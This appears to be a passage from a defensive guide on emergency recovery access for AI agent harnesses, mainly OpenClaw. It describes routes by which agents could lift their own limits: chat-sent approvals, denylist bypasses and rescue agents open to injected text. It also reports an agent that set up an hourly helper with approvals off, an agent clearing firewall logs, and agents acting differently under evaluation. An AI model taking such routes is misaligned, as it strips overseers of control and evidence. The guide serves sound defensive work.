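Google describes granting people temporary access either on a schedule, such as for a week of on-call duty, or on request. Scheduled access is convenient for an engineer who may have to respond at night, but an agent running under that engineer's account would have the same access all week. Access on request is therefore safer where agents share people's accounts.

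A limit on the number of actions is tighter still. Each of He and Yu's certificates works only once. The credentials behind them last 60 seconds on Kubernetes, but the minimum on AWS is 15 minutes, so a credential can remain valid after the change it was for. In their tests, a revocation took up to 5.2 seconds to reach the broker, and an agent could still use a valid certificate during that time.

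### What the system records, and where

The record of each use should include who asked, who approved, what changed and what the emergency was. It has to be stored where neither the agent nor anyone using the emergency credential can edit it. AWS, for example, logs root sessions in its audit service, and a company can send copies of the records to an account that the recovery team doesn't control.

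The system should record refused requests too, so the operator can notice an agent that keeps trying. The broker that He and Yu describe signs a record of each refusal as well as each attempted change.

Repair tools can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The Nvidia scan of the ClawHub rescue kit found that its clean-up script deletes old logs and shortens session files. The script's preview option covers only one kind of clean-up, so someone who expects a preview could delete files by accident.

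### How the normal limits return

Changes made during a session remain after it ends. If an AWS administrator deletes a bucket's policy, the bucket still has no policy after the 15 minutes are up, until somebody writes a new one. If the administrator allowed password recovery, the account may now have a working root password. Once the repair is finished, the administrator should use AWS's separate task for deleting root credentials.

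An emergency mode is easier to end because the harness can automatically turn the checks back on after a fixed time. But restoring the settings from just before the emergency may also restore the fault that caused the lockout. It is safer to return to the last tested configuration and have the operator confirm any repair that should stay.

People also make small exceptions during an emergency, such as adding a folder to the sandbox's allowlist so a build will run. The operator can find these afterwards by comparing the current configuration with the tested copy. Giving each exception an expiry date limits the harm from any the operator misses.

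### OpenClaw's rescue helper

OpenClaw has implemented many of these decisions and revised several of them. OpenClaw's *Crestodian* describes the original version of its repair helper, which could start even if the configuration was missing or invalid, the gateway was down or no agent existed yet. The helper started without a model and used one only to interpret requests it couldn't match to a command.

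OpenClaw has since renamed the helper, which now calls itself OpenClaw, and changed when it starts. According to OpenClaw, the conversational helper now starts only after the default model has answered a test request. If the configuration is invalid, the user gets a conventional setup program that reports the errors and points to a separate repair command. The helper therefore needs a working model connection, which is one of the things that might be broken, but this is acceptable because the user can still run the repair command in a terminal.

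In an intermediate version, the model could change settings without going through the helper's approval process when the helper ran on another company's coding tool, such as Claude Code. According to OpenClaw, the helper's own changes needed approval, but OpenClaw couldn't remove the coding tool's ability to edit files and run commands. OpenClaw later fixed this by accepting only coding tools that it could restrict to the helper's own functions.

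OpenClaw's rescue mode lets an owner who is away from the machine send a repair command through a messaging app such as WhatsApp when the normal agent stops working. OpenClaw accepts only exact commands and never passes them to a model, so injected text can't cause a model to reinterpret them. The commands must come from a named owner in a direct message.

Rescue mode also works only if the sandbox is off and the agent can already run any command without approval. An agent with that much access can already change the configuration by other means, so rescue mode gives it little extra power. On a sandboxed machine, rescue mode could become a way around the sandbox. Operators who use a sandbox therefore have to make repairs at the machine itself, which is safer but inconvenient when they are travelling.

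OpenClaw shows the owner each planned change and makes it only after the owner confirms. The plan expires after 15 minutes, and each confirmation works only once. A newer rescue command from the same person cancels the old plan, so a late confirmation can't trigger it. Earlier versions could allow rescue from group chats and let owners uninstall plugins remotely, but the current version allows neither.

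OpenClaw logs each completed repair in an audit entry with the messaging app, account, sender and any available details of the message's origin. If the configuration changed, the entry also includes hashes of it from before and after, which show that it changed but not how. OpenClaw keeps this history on the same machine, where an agent with unrestricted access could probably alter it.

If an intruder takes over the owner's chat account, most of these protections fail. The intruder passes the identity check and can confirm their own requests, because the confirmation goes to the same chat. They could change settings, restart the gateway or create another agent, and the audit entry would carry the owner's name. They still couldn't install plugins through rescue mode or make it display stored secrets.

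While the normal agent is working, rescue mode adds little to this danger, because the intruder could ask the agent to run commands. It matters more once the agent is down, so an owner who stops the gateway to contain an intrusion should also disconnect the chat account. Otherwise, the intruder might be able to restart the gateway through rescue mode.

OpenClaw could reduce the risk by requiring proof from outside the chat, such as approval in a separate phone app. It could also limit remote rescue to restarting the gateway and restoring a tested configuration. Those two repairs probably cover much of what an owner needs while travelling, so the limit would be worth having even with the extra proof. Until OpenClaw makes these changes, owners can turn on two-factor authentication for the chat account, or keep the sandbox on, which disables remote rescue.

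### A rescue agent with approvals turned off

By contrast, ClawHub's *OpenClaw Rescue Gateway Skill.md* describes a community add-on in which users set up a second gateway with its own agent and control it through the chat service Discord. Users copy the main agent's credentials to the rescue agent and let it run any command without approval. The rescue gateway then stays on as a background service.

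Nvidia's scanner rated the missing approvals as high severity and the copied credentials as medium. But all 63 antivirus products that checked the add-on found nothing wrong, presumably because it contains only instructions and no malicious code.

The add-on and OpenClaw's own rescue mode both require approvals to be off, but only the add-on puts a language model in charge of recovery. That model can run any command, and anyone who can get text to it may be able to influence it. OpenClaw's rescue mode accepts only a fixed set of repairs. The add-on's copy of the credentials also gives an intruder a second place to steal them from.

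A rescue agent's one advantage is that it can investigate faults that no fixed command covers. An operator who wants this could give the agent read-only access and its own limited credentials, start it only when the main agent fails, and make any repairs personally. ClawHub's page similarly recommends separate credentials, trusted Discord users, and keeping approvals on except in a specific emergency. It also advises users to check that they can stop the service afterwards.

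## Auditing and rehearsing the recovery path

Many operators already run an agent on a system with recovery features designed for people. To judge whether the setup is safe, the operator can list every recovery feature, trace each route by which the agent could reach it, record what the feature changes and whether the change survives a restart, and then close or accept each route. The operator can then test whether administrators still have access, because closing routes can also lock them out.

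### Listing the features and tracing the routes

The list should include anything that can lift or change a limit, such as approval commands, launch options, settings files, backup restores, rescue agents and emergency accounts. Product documentation covers most of these. OpenClaw makes some settings easy to find by starting their names with "dangerous" or "dangerously". According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, these settings are break-glass overrides, and a built-in audit tool reports each one that is on. Stray credentials are harder to find because somebody may have left one in a file years ago.

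The operator also needs to know which agents are running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's September guidelines (2026) tell organisations to keep a register of every agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), a joint guide from six security agencies in five countries, recommends regularly comparing such a register with the agents actually running. That comparison could catch a case like the one in OpenAI's tests, where an agent set up an hourly helper with every approval turned off.

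Tracing routes backwards from each feature is easier than imagining everything an agent might try. An agent might reach the same feature by several routes, such as a tool, a file, a local port, a chat command or another program. GitLab's *GHSA-mqpw-46fh-299h* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw from February in which only one of two routes had a proper check. A program needed a specific permission to ask OpenClaw directly to approve a waiting command. Without that permission, it could still send the approval command as a chat message, which OpenClaw carried out using its own internal privileges. The remedy for this confused deputy problem is to check the original sender's permission on both routes.

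Privilege escalation can also happen through another program. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) describes an OpenClaw web interface meant to run a limited set of tools. By default, the interface did not block the tools that start and message other agent sessions. Anyone with the gateway's credential could therefore create or control another agent, which might have wider permissions.

For each route, the operator should record what the agent could change and whether a restart would undo it. Changes that survive a restart usually deserve attention first. Who can send the agent text also matters. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* ranks chats that are open to anyone and whose agent has tools as the first thing to fix.

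Some routes are harmless enough to accept, but operators should record a reason, a responsible person and a review date for each. OpenClaw's audit tool lets operators hide findings they have accepted, though the report still shows that some are hidden. An agent that can run any command without approval could hide more findings, so the operator should keep the list of accepted findings somewhere the agent can't write.

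### Why reading the policy is not enough

OpenClaw operators can write a policy that restricts an agent's tools, for example by reserving some of them for the owner. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes how some tools bypassed this policy before version 2026.4.20. OpenClaw first removed the tools that the policy denied, then added tools from bundled MCP and LSP sources without checking them against the policy. (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and LSP is a standard for giving programs information about source code.) An agent could therefore keep a bundled tool that its operator had denied.

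This flaw, CVE-2026-44998, affected only operators who had set up a bundled source and had a policy that should have blocked one of its tools. Reviewing the policy would not have revealed the flaw, because the mistake was in the order of OpenClaw's steps. It was visible only in the tools the agent ended up with.

According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37328 · Npm · Openclaw*, OpenClaw's fix applies the policy to the bundled tools before adding them to the other tools. It does this in normal runs and during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation.

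Raters did not consider the flaw very serious. Under CVSS 4.0, OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) lists a score of 4.8 and VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) lists 2.3. VulnCheck's score is lower partly because VulnCheck counted the unusual setup as a condition of the attack and assumed no harm to other systems. Both raters assumed that an attacker could read and alter only a little data, so their scores understate the risk if the tool can edit security settings.

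The audit should therefore use the running harness's list of tools and check it in every kind of session, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Even that list can be misleading if it includes a shell. Removing an agent's file-editing tool achieves little if the agent can still edit the same files with shell commands. OpenClaw's audit tool warns about this combination.

Automated audits can have a similar blind spot. OpenClaw's standard audit reads the configuration and files without loading the plugins, and only the deeper version tries to check the live gateway. The audit can also warn about the version of Node, the software that runs OpenClaw, but it checks the copy running the audit, and the gateway may be running on a different, older copy.

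The security-testing company Bishop Fox recommends in *Otto Support* that powerful tools check the caller's role when they run, in addition to any filter that hides them. This check could still block the agent if the filter failed to hide a tool.

### A worked example

Suppose a furniture shop runs an agent on an office server. The agent reads customers' emails, updates the website and answers staff in a team chat, and its shell commands run in a sandbox. Two administrators look after it. They find eight recovery features, and public advisories have described every kind of escalation route they find.

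| Recovery feature | Route from the agent | Effect | Survives a restart? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings editor | The agent's settings tool | Can turn off approvals and the sandbox | Yes | Close: make the tool read-only |
| Approval of one blocked command | A chat command, since the agent can post in the team chat | Lets that command run | The approval does not, but the command's results may | Close: move approvals to a phone app |
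| Emergency mode without a sandbox | A local port that the agent's shell can reach | Lifts the limits on all later commands | No, but changes made in this mode may | Close: block the port from the sandbox and require a credential kept elsewhere |
| Approval setting in a project file | The agent's permission to edit project files | Turns off approvals for that project | Yes | Close: ignore this setting in project files |
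| Restore of an earlier configuration | A bundled tool that the tool policy misses | Can bring back weaker settings | Yes | Close: update the harness and add a role check to the tool |
| Rescue agent with approvals off | A web interface, using a gateway password left in a file | Runs any command under the rescue agent's account | The session does not, but its changes may | Close: remove the rescue agent and replace the password |
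| Restart with current settings | A chat command | Interrupts unfinished work | No lasting change | Accept, with an alert for each restart |
| Emergency login account | None found: the key is in a safe and is only for a computer without an agent | Full control of the company's logins | Yes | Keep and test |

Letting the agent trigger a restart is safe only because the administrators have blocked it from changing settings. Some settings take effect only after a restart, so an agent that could do both could save a weaker setting and then restart to apply it. Microsoft similarly warns that permissions that look reasonable separately can be dangerous together.

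Before making these changes, the administrators should recheck their list of plausible lockouts. Without the rescue agent, somebody has to repair a broken configuration at the server. If approvals move to a phone app, both administrators need the app, or one lost phone could stop all approvals. If the login service fails, they still have the emergency account. The shop can probably accept a slower repair at night, but a hospital might need a second on-call administrator before it could close the same routes.

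### Testing that the agent is refused

In a refusal test, the agent's software attempts an action that a closed route should now prevent, such as writing to a protected settings file. Administrators should run the test on a disposable copy of the system with no real data or credentials.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that the protection works, because the test might have used the wrong folder or the network might have been down. As a control, the administrators need to repeat the same attempt with only that protection removed. If the attempt fails with the protection on and succeeds with it off, the protection was responsible. OX's test of DeepSeek Harness used matched sessions in this way. If both attempts fail, the administrators can't tell whether the protection works and need to fix the test.

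To test a sandbox or file permission, a script should attempt the forbidden action using the agent's account and tools, without a model choosing what to do. If administrators instead ask the agent to break a rule and it declines, they have tested the model's behavior without testing the sandbox. The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations.

Testing the model is still worthwhile, and the agencies recommend regularly assessing whether agents can get around safeguards such as monitors and human approval. These assessments take many more attempts than testing a file permission, which should produce the same result every time, whereas a reviewing model may not. A model that lets through 5.8% of harmful requests would still refuse 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take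 about 300 refusals in a row. Few small operators will run that many tests, so they should prefer fixed limits wherever a single failure would be serious.

### Testing that a person can get in

A recovery drill checks that a locked-out administrator can regain control within a set time. The administrator should start with no open sessions, because an existing session can hide a login fault, as it did for some Cloudflare customers during the November 2025 outage. The clock should keep running after login until the administrator completes a repair. Microsoft similarly recommends checking that emergency accounts can perform administrative tasks as well as sign in.

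Recovery time can depend heavily on when a lockout happens. Suppose the furniture shop wants to regain control within an hour. On a Tuesday morning, the administrators take 5 minutes to reach each other, 10 to open the safe and 20 to log in and make the repair, for a total of 35. On a Sunday night, they take 20 minutes to reach each other and 40 to get to the safe. Opening it and making the repair still take 30, for a total of 90. A drill held only during office hours would not have revealed that the shop must move the key or accept a longer limit. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends an approval process that works outside business hours, with substitutes for approvers who are unavailable.

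Microsoft's drill also includes checking who may use the emergency accounts and confirming that nobody has registered a personal phone or personal details on them. Microsoft advises telling security monitoring staff that a drill is under way. This prevents a false alarm but makes it hard to learn whether they would have noticed on their own. One compromise is to tell them the day but not the hour, and ask them to report when the alert arrives.

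If an agent may have caused the lockout, the administrator should stop it before repairing anything, because the agent may otherwise undo the repair. Microsoft recommends practising this too, by disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its changes. The drill should confirm that the agent's existing sessions stop working, since removing a permission might not affect them. The six agencies describe a scenario in which an agent keeps using permissions that the software checked only at start-up.

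### How often to test

Official guidance varies on when to run recovery drills. Microsoft recommends one at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff or in the organisation's Entra subscriptions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre requires a test when an organisation first sets up emergency access and after each fundamental change to its infrastructure. The US government's FedRAMP programme, which approves cloud services for federal use, requires a practical exercise of the wider contingency plan at least once a year, according to Cloudaware's *CP-4 Contingency Plan Testing (L)(M)(H)*.

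Rehearsing the use of an emergency account every 90 days is a sensible default. If drills were a year apart, key holders could leave or change phones in between, while monthly drills would take the key out of its safe more often than necessary. A single agent that its owner can reinstall in an hour needs much less rehearsal.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also tells organisations to disable privileged access after 45 days without use, which could interfere with this schedule. If an organisation applied that rule to an emergency account it tested every 90 days, the account would be disabled before each test. Microsoft avoids this by exempting emergency credentials from automatic clean-up. An organisation that follows both sets of advice should make the same exception and record it.

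Refusal tests for fixed limits can run automatically, so there is little reason to wait for the next quarter. Operators should run them before any of these changes reaches the live agent:

- a new version of the harness, or a change to its defaults
- a new plugin, tool server or messaging app
- a new credential or program on the agent's machine
- a change to the sandbox, or to the account the agent runs under
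- a new model, if a model decides which requests to approve

OpenClaw's history shows why a product update belongs on this list. As OpenClaw added settings, its denylist no longer covered them all, and a related flaw in bundled tools followed soon after the fix for CVE-2026-44998. OffSeq's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* explains that OpenClaw could fail to apply a denylist when a bundled tool connection started a new session, which could give a less trusted user more power to run commands than the operator intended. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.5.12. An operator who stopped after testing the April fix could easily have missed the May flaw.

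A drill is also useful before a planned, risky change. AWS's *Break glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a payment company that tested its emergency access in more than 50 accounts before moving its Kubernetes clusters. The move caused no lockouts. The company might have avoided them without the test, but it would have been able to get back in if one had occurred.

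### What to alert on, and where to keep the log

An emergency account should be used so rarely that every sign-in can trigger an alert. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* also recommends alerts for password and role changes. AWS recommends logging successful and failed attempts, and alerting when someone uses emergency access with no declared emergency. Microsoft's rule of alerting on every sign-in is safer for a small number of accounts, because an intruder or an agent could also act during a genuine emergency. Checking for a declared emergency is still useful for deciding which alerts are most urgent, provided the agent can't declare one itself.

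The operator should get an alert when the agent tries to use a recovery feature, when anyone loosens the agent's limits, and when its log stops arriving. The log may stop because of a network fault or because something has turned it off.

The six agencies give an example of why the agent must not be able to change or delete the log. A company gives an agent wide access to its computers so the agent can install security updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to install an update and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review every request to delete a log before it is carried out.

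A NIST control goes further and requires audit records to be kept on a physically different system from the one they describe. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* reproduces NIST's explanation that this keeps an intruder who compromises the system from automatically compromising the records. The furniture shop could do this fairly cheaply by sending its logs to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't let the server change old ones.

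A protected log can still contain errors. DeepSeek Harness recorded the agent's change as the user's, and storing that entry on another machine would have preserved the mistake. The Australian guidelines therefore require each agent to have its own identity, separate from its users' accounts. Microsoft recommends logging that identity, along with the role the agent used, the person it was acting for, the action, the resource affected and a reference number that links the steps of the task.

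Anyone who uses an emergency account should also write down their name, the reason and each change they make, on paper if necessary. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the system may not log what someone does with such an account, and that a shared account doesn't identify the person using it.

### What to do after each use

Administrators should save the logs before cleaning anything up, since a repair can overwrite them. They can then end the emergency access by closing every session and cancelling any temporary permissions or tokens that came from it.

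Next, they should replace the credential. The Australian guidelines require its custodian to change it after anyone else has had access, and then to test the new one. Routine drills don't require a change if the custodian carries them out. This rule makes most sense for passwords, which people can remember or copy. With a hardware key, it is more important to check that nobody registered a second key while the account was open.

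The administrators should also compare the current settings with the last approved copy. They should check for new accounts, plugins, scheduled jobs and sandbox exceptions, as well as the setting they meant to repair. Replacing the emergency credential would not remove an account created with it. Any change they want to keep should go through normal approval and into a new approved copy.

Someone who did not use the break-glass access should review how it was used. In Microsoft's review, the reviewer first decides whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then checks whether each action fitted that purpose. If an agent was involved, the reviewer should also find out whether injected text, an unfinished task or a person's mistake led to the request, since each needs a different remedy.

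### Signs that a recovery path is failing

Some problems show up in the records before they cause a lockout or let an agent through:

- People use emergency access for routine work. AWS gives the example of staff who find it easier than the normal process for making changes. In the Norwegian hospitals, heavy use made misuse hard to spot. The operator should fix the normal process, or staff will look for another way around it.
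- A credential has expired, a key is missing or a drill takes longer than the limit. Even one failed drill means that the organisation may have no way back in, so it should make the repair and repeat the drill straight away.
- The log names an administrator who was asleep or on holiday, or gives the user as the source of a change that the agent made. The operator should suspend the agent until the log can tell them apart, because a review based on those entries could blame the wrong person.
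- Nobody responds to the alert during a drill. The alert may be going to a former employee or to an inbox full of false alarms.
- Temporary exceptions and accepted findings keep accumulating after their review dates.
- The number of refused requests falls to zero after an update. The agent may have stopped trying, but the update may also have removed the check, and a refusal test can settle which.
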